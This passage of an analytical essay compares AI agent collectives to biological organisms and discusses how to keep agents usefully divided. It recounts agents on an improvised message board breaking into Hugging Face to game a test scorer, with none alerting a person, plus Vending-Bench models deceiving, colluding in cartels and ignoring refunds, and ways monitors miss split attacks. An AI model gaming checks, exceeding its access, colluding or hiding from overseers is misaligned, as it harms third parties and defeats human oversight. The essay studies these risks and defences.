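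Hamilton's rule gives a rough way to compare these choices with altruism among kin. It says that helping relatives pays if rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the relatives' total gain and c is the helper's loss. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its test and gives it up for an experiment that raises the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. The agent gives up 0.05 expected passes and the others gain 0.3 in total, so the rule favours the experiment if r is above about 0.17. For an agent with a 60% chance of passing, r would have to be above 2, which is impossible because even clones have an r of only 1. The recruiters chose their volunteers much as the rule would suggest. Similarly, honeybee workers usually take up the dangerous job of foraging late in life, when they have less to lose.

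The comparison doesn't explain why the agents volunteered. A gene for helping spreads because the relatives who benefit also carry it, but an agent that passed its test did not produce more copies like itself. The willingness to help must have come from somewhere else, and OpenAI attributes it to its models learning to collaborate in training. The volunteers may also have been obedient rather than altruistic, or believed they were giving up nothing.

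Still, agents gave one another more than a purely selfish agent would. They usually shared discoveries even when doing so had no clear benefit to their own tasks. METR found only a few explicit trades and no free-riding, although agents preferred projects that could also help them. The notes that OpenAI's agents exchanged in training looked like trade or habit. Habit or concern for peers fits the sharing on the July board better than trade does.

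### Refusals, silence and the loss of the coordinators

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. Participation rose sharply from about 20% after one agent showed that a method of getting data out of Hugging Face worked.

Many of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part ("peers doing it"). Anderson cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. He thinks such failures are highly correlated, so when one instance goes wrong, others in the same situation probably will too, even if none has a lasting harmful goal.

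At most 53 of the 533 agents stayed out, and they may have had many reasons. METR describes only one agent that refused outright to take part. It recognised another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and kept away from them. A different agent had the access to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It did not do so because of the ethical risk, but it continued with the rest of the attack.

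In one case, an objection changed what another agent did. An agent that had gained access to someone's email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The objector seems to have been the agent that found the credentials used to start the attack. The veto rule let a single agent stop a harmful step, but only because the agent proposing it had asked.

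No agent alerted a person. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their job, others saw no way to do so, and some took their concerns to the board instead.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 400 chance of alerting someone, the probability that none of them would was only about 5%. So either the chance was even lower or the agents did not decide independently. Either way, adding more agents of the same kind would have done little to protect Hugging Face.

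An accident weakened the group more than any objection did. At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. All eleven agents that Sol had classified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR thinks an outside process probably ended the runs, but doesn't know why. Activity against Hugging Face fell steeply, well before the company shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

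The fall may have happened because the group depended on its leaders. It may also have happened because many ordinary members disappeared at the same moment as the leaders, or because the attack had produced little of use about the scorer.

The group did not dissolve completely, either. By July 13 a new coordinator had emerged, and it apparently introduced the signed messages. Agents that found the board after that date also began signing their messages. Messages stayed on the board after the agents that wrote them had stopped running, so newcomers could still learn the group's practices from them.

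### Whether such groups become more ambitious

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that groups like this one will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. Writing while outside investigations were still under way, he describes the evidence from the incident as mixed. His argument has three parts, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

Groups form when an agent gets stuck and recruits others. This is more likely to happen to an agent with an ambitious goal, which takes more computing power, skill and access than a modest one. Anderson expects that, as models improve, only the most ambitious agents will still get stuck often, so a larger share of new groups will have ambitious goals.

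The July agents did look for one another after faulty tasks left them stuck, but their goals were modest. The agent that asked for a missing protein file in May was also stuck because of a faulty task, and a more skilled agent would still have lacked the file. As long as developers give agents broken tasks, groups will also form around small aims.

Goals could drift inside an existing group. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, those with more ambitious ones have more reason to seek influence, so their goals should spread. Anderson admits that this is more speculative, and that the July group stayed focused on its test results. METR's account supports him about the July group, since the main coordinator seems to have lost interest in the attack when it turned up nothing about the test. But the group's methods escalated from asking for ideas to breaking into a company, so its narrow goal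 made little difference to the people at Hugging Face.

The third part, selection, is the claim that whatever destroys groups will leave the most persistent and best hidden ones. Anderson thinks the survivors will also be more ambitious. His example is that OpenAI wiped the first message board and agents later built another. He writes that OpenAI had not detected the first board. According to OpenAI, some of its staff had noticed agents using it by late June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of it. The wipe did not select among rival groups, however. The agents of July 8 were new instances that started a new board, so what survived was the model's tendency to build one. The closest thing to competition was between the two boards in the July tests. The later one quickly became more popular, but there is no sign that its members were more ambitious.

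Anderson adds that accounts of the incident will almost certainly end up in the training data of future models, which could strengthen their tendency to form such groups. He does not expect a large effect.

### How united the group was

The July group reached the first grade of unification, coordinated action. Its members divided work, followed common rules and carried out an attack together. They also had part of the second grade, a common interest, because a way to deceive the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. But this interest was incomplete, because the experiments that were best for the group could be worst for the agent that ran them, so recruiters had to pressure some volunteers.

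There is little evidence that the group reached the third grade, in which all parts share one set of goals. Each agent had its own test to pass, and a small fraction worked only on that. The agents that sacrificed real prospects for the others came closest, but most volunteers believed they had little to lose. In Queller and Strassmann's terms, the group was a society with a great deal of cooperation and some conflict.

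Cooperation was also unusually easy for these agents. OpenAI scored each test separately, so one agent's success took nothing away from another's. By contrast, the three copies in Anthropic's language experiment fought when given incompatible tasks. Agents on the July board also clashed mainly over things they had to share, such as files that only one of them could safely change. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether such a group would hold together if its members had to compete for something they all wanted.

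The attack did not require that much unity. Each agent could join for the sake of its own test, without caring about the group or wanting to harm Hugging Face. The agents' separate goals did not protect the company, because the same break-in was useful to hundreds of them.

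## What keeps a collective divided, unplanned and by design

Separate goals did not keep the July agents divided, but some kinds of disunity are harder to remove. Conflict persists inside animals after hundreds of millions of years of selection for unity, and owners can deliberately divide their AI collectives.

### Why conflict survives inside organisms

A tumour grows through selection within a group. Cells sometimes mutate when they divide, and a mutant that divides more often than its neighbours leaves more descendants in the body. Suppose ordinary cells only replace themselves, while each mutant cell leaves 1.1 cells on average per round of division. One mutant becomes about 14,000 cells after 100 rounds and 190 million after 200. The lineage will die with the animal, but that doesn't slow its growth before then.

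Bodies have several defences against such cells. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) lists five kinds of cooperation that a body needs: cells must limit their division, die when they should, share resources, divide labour and maintain their surroundings. Aktipis and her colleagues linked breakdowns in each to cancer or something like it in many species. In Aktipis's account, bodies suppress cheating cells just strongly enough to survive and function until reproductive age. The owner of an AI collective will probably also stop removing conflict once removing more would cost more than it saves.

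Genes inside one genome can conflict too. A transposon is a stretch of DNA that inserts copies of itself elsewhere in the genome, which can help it reach more offspring even if it does nothing for the animal. Other selfish elements break the fairness of meiosis. Suppose such an element gets into a fraction d of a carrier's eggs or sperm, instead of the usual half, and reduces the carrier's number of offspring by a fraction s. While it is rare, it spreads if

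2d(1 − s) > 1

If d is 0.9, the element can spread even when its carriers have 40% fewer offspring. Selection then favors genes elsewhere in the genome that suppress it, and any variant of the element that escapes suppression spreads. *Considering internal conflict in the face of natural product biosynthesis* describes the result as perpetual cycles of adaptation and counter-adaptation.

Conflict is also harder to control once the parts of a group can no longer leave. Aktipis built simulations in which agents cooperated or defected and could move away from bad partners. In the group version, each agent stayed only if enough of its group cooperated, a rule that needs no memory, reputation or punishment. Groups full of defectors broke up while cooperative groups lasted, so cooperators increasingly met other cooperators. They did better than defectors under most conditions, provided they left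 groups in which more than half the members defected.

Cells that can reproduce only as part of a body can no longer leave partners that cheat. Aktipis suggests this may be why bodies and insect colonies need such elaborate ways of suppressing cheats. An AI agent that works for an independent owner may be able to drop a partner that cheats it, but a subagent normally cannot leave its orchestrator. Tighter teams may therefore need more policing, even though they look more united.

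Multicellular organisms vary so much in size and complexity that their lineages have probably resolved conflict between cells to different degrees, according to *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*. Theory, by contrast, predicts that complex bodies can evolve only if they suppress this conflict completely.

The persistence of cancer counts against the idea that unification always runs to completion, but it is little reassurance about safety. The conflict that survives in organisms comes from parts that gain at the expense of the whole, which need not help anyone outside it. A tumour can kill a wolf, for example, without making it spare the sheep. Premise 3 of the safety argument is that nothing restores disunity as strongly as other pressures remove it. Refuting it in a way that matters for safety would require a force that, unlike cancer,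 preserves parts that obstruct harmful plans.

### Unity that depends on circumstances

Some groups are united only part of the time. While food is plentiful, cells of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium* hunt bacteria separately and compete with one another. When they starve, they gather into a slug, and some die forming a stalk that lifts the others to where they can disperse. Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues call this contextual organismality, meaning the same parts act like an organism in one setting and like competitors in another.

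The trigger can be a stage of life instead of hunger. A hawkmoth caterpillar eats the leaves of the jimsonweed plant, but the adult moth pollinates its flowers and doubles the plant's production of seeds and fruit. The same trigger can also have different effects in different bacteria. Crowding causes *Pseudomonas* to form a biofilm, a community of cells attached to a surface, but in *Vibrio* it suppresses biofilms and lets the cells disperse.

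Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues propose that a true organism is a group that stays cooperative across widely different contexts. They also suggest that context-dependent unity may be a stage on the way to permanent unity. Biologists could test this hypothesis by comparing related partnerships that differ in how closely the partners depend on each other.

By this standard, today's AI collectives are far from organisms. Copies of one Claude model sabotaged each other over a programming language, while copies of an OpenAI model shared their discoveries on a message board. The models differed, but so did the situations. Only one program could occupy the server, whereas any number of agents could use the same trick against a scorer. An owner who tests a collective in one situation therefore learns little about how united it will be in another.

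Scarcity can unite a collective or divide it. Starving amoebae gain by uniting because a stalk carries some of them to food that none could have reached alone. The July agents likewise looked for one another when they got stuck. But the agents that flooded a job queue also faced scarcity, and joining forces could not have created more places in it.

Patten, in *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality*, argues that internal conflict may also dissolve a collective that had become a single individual, undoing a major transition, and that theorists have paid this possibility little attention. He proposes two measures of how far a collective still counts as one individual. Trait unity is higher the less the parts differ in which strategy would be best for each, and fitness unity is higher the less harm their conflicts could do. Two agents that prefer different names for a file have low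 trait unity, but their fitness unity stays high because little depends on the name. If they prefer incompatible target languages, both are low. Patten expects some reversions to leave a compromise between competing sub-agents instead of a single individual.

AI collectives should be easier to divide again than organisms. Mitochondria can no longer live independently, but a subagent that runs on a general model can usually do a whole job by itself. An owner could split a team in an afternoon by giving its members different instructions. This would be harder if developers trained small specialised models that worked only inside one team.

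The breakup of one collective may allow a smaller one to form inside it. Cancer breaks the body's unity, but as a tumour develops, different lineages of cancer cells can start to cooperate. For instance, a few of them may release signals that make blood vessels grow towards the whole tumour. The July agents did something similar when they began to work for one another, although OpenAI had intended them to work alone. The cells in a tumour also still compete, and Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues cite a treatment strategy that exploits this. Doctors deliberately leave some drug-sensitive cells alive, which compete with the resistant ones and slow their growth.

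### Unplanned division among AI agents

Agents with different owners have different instructions, and this is probably the most durable source of division. Two companies bidding for one contract want opposite results, and making their agents more capable does not change that. More capable agents may just settle the conflict more peacefully, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's language experiment. Owners who discover such a settlement can preserve the division by correcting or replacing an agent that gave up its task, and they have a motive to do so. But they will defend only their own interests. Agents for rival firms could still agree to mislead a regulator, because both firms would gain.

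Copying agents for their individual success also preserves conflict, since it rewards getting ahead of teammates. Whether this continues depends more on what owners choose to copy than on how capable the agents are. The conflict could grow if agents controlled their own copying. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports that an agent can already split into copies, assign them different subtasks and recombine the results. Copies that soon merge again have little to compete for. A copy that kept its own customers and memory would be more like a tumour cell, growing at the expense of the whole, and would be unlikely to protect outsiders.

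Specialisation gives agents different knowledge. A subagent that reviews security may notice a danger that a subagent in charge of sales would miss. However, many specialists are the same general model with different instructions and tools, so an orchestrator can reassign them at any time. As models gain skills and handle longer contexts, one agent will also be able to do the work of several specialists. Deeper specialisation makes agents depend on one another, as liver and nerve cells do, and removes their ability to act separately. This brings the group closer to a major transition.

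Agents also stay divided because they can't share all their information. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500. Large groups cannot keep everyone informed through direct messages, although a shared log needs only one connection per agent. Anderson points out that current models rarely connect findings from different fields unprompted, even when they can recall both and follow the connection when asked. Longer contexts, better memory and better summaries should weaken these limits. Secrecy between companies will probably last longer, because companies have commercial reasons to keep it.

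As systems improve, divisions caused by clumsiness are likely to fade first. Divisions caused by competing owners should last, but they protect outsiders only when one of the owners has a reason to care about those outsiders. Anyone who wants agents to obstruct harmful plans will have to design them to do so.

### Separate rewards and restricted communication

The simplest way to divide a team by design is to score each agent on its own task. OpenAI did this in its July tests, but separate rewards gave the agents no reason to oppose one another. Agents become rivals only if one agent's gain is another's loss, and rewards that work this way also encourage sabotage.

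A more promising design gives one agent a reason to find fault with the others' work. Suppose an auditing agent earns 1 point for each real problem it reports and loses c points for each false alarm. If it thinks a problem is real with probability p, reporting it pays when

p − (1 − p)c > 0, which gives p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 4 the auditor should report only problems it considers at least 80% likely to be real. With c = 0.25 it should report anything above 20%, so the owner hears about more dangers but also spends more time on false alarms. The owner needs an independent way to check which reports were right, and the auditor's earnings must not depend on whether the team finishes.

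Separate rewards can make the work worse, as in the earlier example where two agents scored on their own payoffs both learned to shirk. Giving only an auditor a separate reward avoids most of this loss, because the other agents can keep a joint reward. Owners of coding teams already have some reason to pay for an auditor, since one that finds dangerous plans could also find ordinary bugs. They have less reason to reward it for finding dangers that would never harm them.

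Restricting communication should make it hard for agents to plan together, even if their interests agree. But closing every channel has proved difficult. OpenAI's agents built a message board out of shared storage, and Anthropic's sellers matched prices by reading public listings. Anderson describes another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026, in which instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

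Agents can work in isolation with little loss when the work splits into separate parts, but teams that have to build one program must exchange information. Developers who run safety tests have the strongest reason to isolate agents despite this drawback, because they learn little about an agent that got its answer from another. Companies that use agents for ordinary jobs will usually want them to talk to each other. These companies could at least confine messages to a channel that people can read, which would take little effort and leave a record. Such records are useful only while messages mean what they appear to mean, and Anderson warns that training agents under a monitor may push them to hide information in harmless-looking text.

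### Models from different developers

Copies of one model tend to overlook the same dangers, so an owner might combine models from several developers, which have different weights and training. The protection depends on whether the models also make different mistakes, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models had different developers and designs.

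Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured how similar models' mistakes were after adjusting for accuracy, since two very accurate models will often agree just because both are right. Mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train on other models' output, which may explain part of the similarity.

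To see what correlation does to a pair of reviewers, let p be the chance that each of them misses a dangerous plan, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous plans, the pair performs like this:

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Plans that both miss |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
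| 1 | 10% |

A second reviewer is still useful when its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, but it lets through more than five times as many dangerous plans as an independent one would. If errors keep converging as models improve, mixing models from different developers will help less.

However, these studies measured mostly factual and reasoning errors. Models that share those errors may still differ greatly in whether they refuse to take part in something harmful, because that depends heavily on how each developer trained its model to behave. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six runs of a simulated market, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655. Developers could learn more by measuring how often models from different companies miss or tolerate the same harmful plan.

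Mixing models has drawbacks. A weaker model can make the whole team perform worse, and the owner has to deal with two suppliers and let both see the work. Large customers may accept this, since having two suppliers helps them bargain over prices and keep working if one service fails. AI developers have more reason to object, because they would have to show their unreleased research to a competitor's model. Yet the July attack began in their internal systems. Anderson says monitors are usually different models from the agents they watch, but still rarely come from a different model family.

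### Independent reviewers

A reviewer from another developer can still miss an attack split into pieces, like that of the GTG-1002 hackers, if it sees only one piece. Makins and colleagues, cited by Anderson, showed that monitoring each agent's records separately fails against such attacks. As far as Anderson knows, all current methods monitor records this way. An independent reviewer therefore needs to see how the pieces fit together, which means reading far more text.

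The reviewer also needs to be independent of the result. If its owner earns money only when the team finishes, the reviewer has the same incentive as the team to let a profitable but harmful plan through. A company could instead hire an outside reviewer for a fixed fee and let it contact a person who doesn't manage the project.

Whether a company will pay for a reviewer depends on who bears the damage from accidents. Suppose 1 in 10,000 jobs causes $100,000 of damage, and a reviewer would prevent half of these accidents at a cost of $0.50 per job. The review prevents $5 of expected damage per job, ten times what it costs. But if 95% of the damage falls on outsiders, the company saves only $0.25 per job and has no financial reason to buy the review. If the company were liable for all the damage, it would buy the same review at the same price.

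Owners are most attracted to review when dangers to outsiders also look like dangers to themselves. A bank that checks its agents for fraud protects both its customers and its own licence. But few customers would know whether a company's agents had considered attacking a third party and decided against it, so preventing such an attack does little for a careful company's reputation.

### Training agents to resist each other

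Developers can also train an agent to stay with its task when other agents try to deceive or recruit it. In theory, this protects a group against the spread of harmful ideas. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found such spread easy to reduce at present, and Weckbecker and colleagues (2026), who studied a form that works through hidden associations and would be much harder to filter. Such resistance would help against both, but training for it may also teach the agent other things.

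The best evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The model starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers and answers customers, and its score depends only on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models compete in the same place and can send each other emails, goods and money.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, the company that runs the test, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all deceived others and sought power in their attempts to win. Anthropic dropped the training it blamed for such conduct when it made Opus 4.8, but the conduct did not disappear as completely as Anderson suggests. Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, but the model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors had.

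Opus 4.8 also made much less money, doing worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models in the solo test and losing to GPT-5.5. This suggests that the omitted training had commercial value. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* notes that this training also covered business skills, so the results don't show how much of that value came from resistance to other agents, or which kind of training produced the lying. Anthropic could find out by training one version of a model on each kind.

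The misconduct later returned. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in the first five runs with it. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later considered proposing it under the label of "market stabilization". Five runs are few, but they show that the improvement in Opus 4.8 did not carry over to every later Claude model. Other parts of training may produce the same conduct, or Anthropic may have restored some of the omitted training.

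A round of the Arena in July 2026 put Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The models knew their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms, so they could not tell which model each rival ran on. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 still colluded with rival agents. Models from different developers can therefore form cartels without recognising copies of themselves.

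Training agents to resist each other could lead to more collusion, because an agent that learns to guard its own profit has no reason to turn down a profitable deal with a rival. It will resist a supplier that tries to overcharge it, but it will also join a cartel that lets it overcharge customers. To protect third parties, a developer would have to train agents to resist tempting offers as well as hostile ones, and penalize harm to third parties in the training score.

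Owners have good reason to pay for agents that resist being cheated, because agents that negotiate with strangers lose money otherwise. The July round gives some hope that this resistance doesn't require dishonesty, since the winner refunded far more to its customers than Opus 5 did. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 reasoned in one run that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. Resistance can also make agents less safe. Anderson warns that an agent that holds more firmly to its goal may be less willing to let people correct it.

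### Institutions for many agents

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect intelligence to keep growing through interaction among many people and AI systems, rather than end in a single dominant mind. They want to build conflict and oversight into the institutions that connect these people and systems. For example, a labour ministry's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI might check whether another branch of government assesses risks lawfully. Companies have little reason to protect outsiders, and having governments pay for these auditors would solve part of that problem.

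They compare such institutions to a courtroom, which works because it has defined roles for a judge, attorneys and a jury, whoever fills them. On this view, an agent's identity matters less than whether it can fulfil its role. The experiments with AI agents partly support this. Different instructions were enough to turn three copies of one model into bitter opponents, so a prosecuting agent could probably oppose a defending agent even if both ran on the same weights. But independent judgement is harder for institutions to create than opposing interests, because copies in different roles may still share a blind spot, and then no one in the courtroom will raise the problem.

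Evans and colleagues also draw on their research into "societies of thought", in which the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produce something like a debate between perspectives while they work on a problem. The researchers improved the models' reasoning by encouraging this behaviour, which also increases when developers reward models only for accuracy. So pressure to perform well can preserve disagreement, at least about how to solve a problem. But all the perspectives serve the same task, so a debate over the best way to break into a server won't protect the server's owner.

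In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general human-level ability may first appear in a group of narrower agents with complementary skills, which they call a patchwork AGI. If so, a developer could test every agent separately and miss what the group can do. The paper proposes putting agents in "sandbox economies", markets wholly or partly sealed off from the human economy, with transaction rules, auditable records, reputations and outside oversight.

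A strength of this proposal is that it regulates what agents can do together even if they become closely united. But the Arena shows that a market alone does not keep its members competing, since agents there can trade freely and form cartels. A sandbox would need to detect collusion, and an agent's good reputation among its trading partners might come from being a reliable cartel member. Sealing the market also makes it less useful, so companies will want to open it as soon as the agents do valuable work.

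*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) separates three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goals may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents may collude, which means cooperating when people need them not to. Because conflict and collusion are separate dangers, no single level of unity is safe in all cases. Training agents to settle disputes may make it easier for them to form cartels, and training them to distrust each other may cause turf wars.

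In a usefully divided collective, an auditor and a coding team can agree on a file format but not on hiding a security flaw. A single measure of cooperativeness can't distinguish these cases, and testing each agent alone won't show whether the whole group is safe. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction can form a group that doesn't accept it.

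### Rules that bind every competitor

Many of these designs make a company's product slower or more expensive, so competition discourages them. Suppose an agent team can do a job for $6, and an independent reviewer adds $1. If only one company pays for the reviewer, it has to charge more than its rivals or accept a lower profit. If a rule requires every company to pay for one, none loses customers to a less careful rival. Buyers pay more or buy somewhat less, and the review protects outsiders.

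Such a rule removes the penalty for being more careful than competitors, but each company could still save the dollar by breaking the rule or following it only on paper. A reviewer that approves everything is cheap and causes no delays, so inspectors would have to test reviewers by hiding harmful plans among ordinary jobs and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would be easier to check than whether a developer trained its agents to care about different things.

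Some forms of division suit this approach better than others. A regulator can check whether a company keeps a record of messages, uses a reviewer from another developer and gives that reviewer access to the whole plan. Requiring separate rewards for agents would be much less useful, as the July attack shows. A ban on AI cartels would also need strong enforcement, because Fable 5 considered a price-fixing deal after recognising that it was illegal.

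Rules are also easier to apply when one organisation controls all the agents and can answer for what they do. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) divides multi-agent systems into tiers by how they are governed and treats agents under a single authority as a separate case. When agents belong to several owners, each owner may follow the rules while nobody sees what the agents are doing as a group. A regulator might then have to require a shared record, which companies will resist because it could expose their secrets.

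Companies could escape a badly written rule in other ways. If it applied only to teams, they could give the whole job to one agent, which would remove the team's internal checks along with its disagreements. A rule based on what a system can do, such as change a live server or send money, would cover both teams and single agents. A rule that applied only to products on sale would not cover the internal tests in which the July agents met. If a rule applied in only one country, careful companies there would still compete with careless ones abroad, much as defectors in Aktipis's simulations did best when they could easily find new partners.

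A common rule could even reduce diversity. If regulators approved only one or two reviewing models, most companies would use them, and a plan that got past one reviewer would get past it at every company that used it. Regulators could avoid this by setting a standard for what reviewers must catch and letting several developers meet it in different ways. Regulators would also have to test the reviewers together, because if two models each catch 90% of harmful plans but miss the same ones, using both adds little protection.
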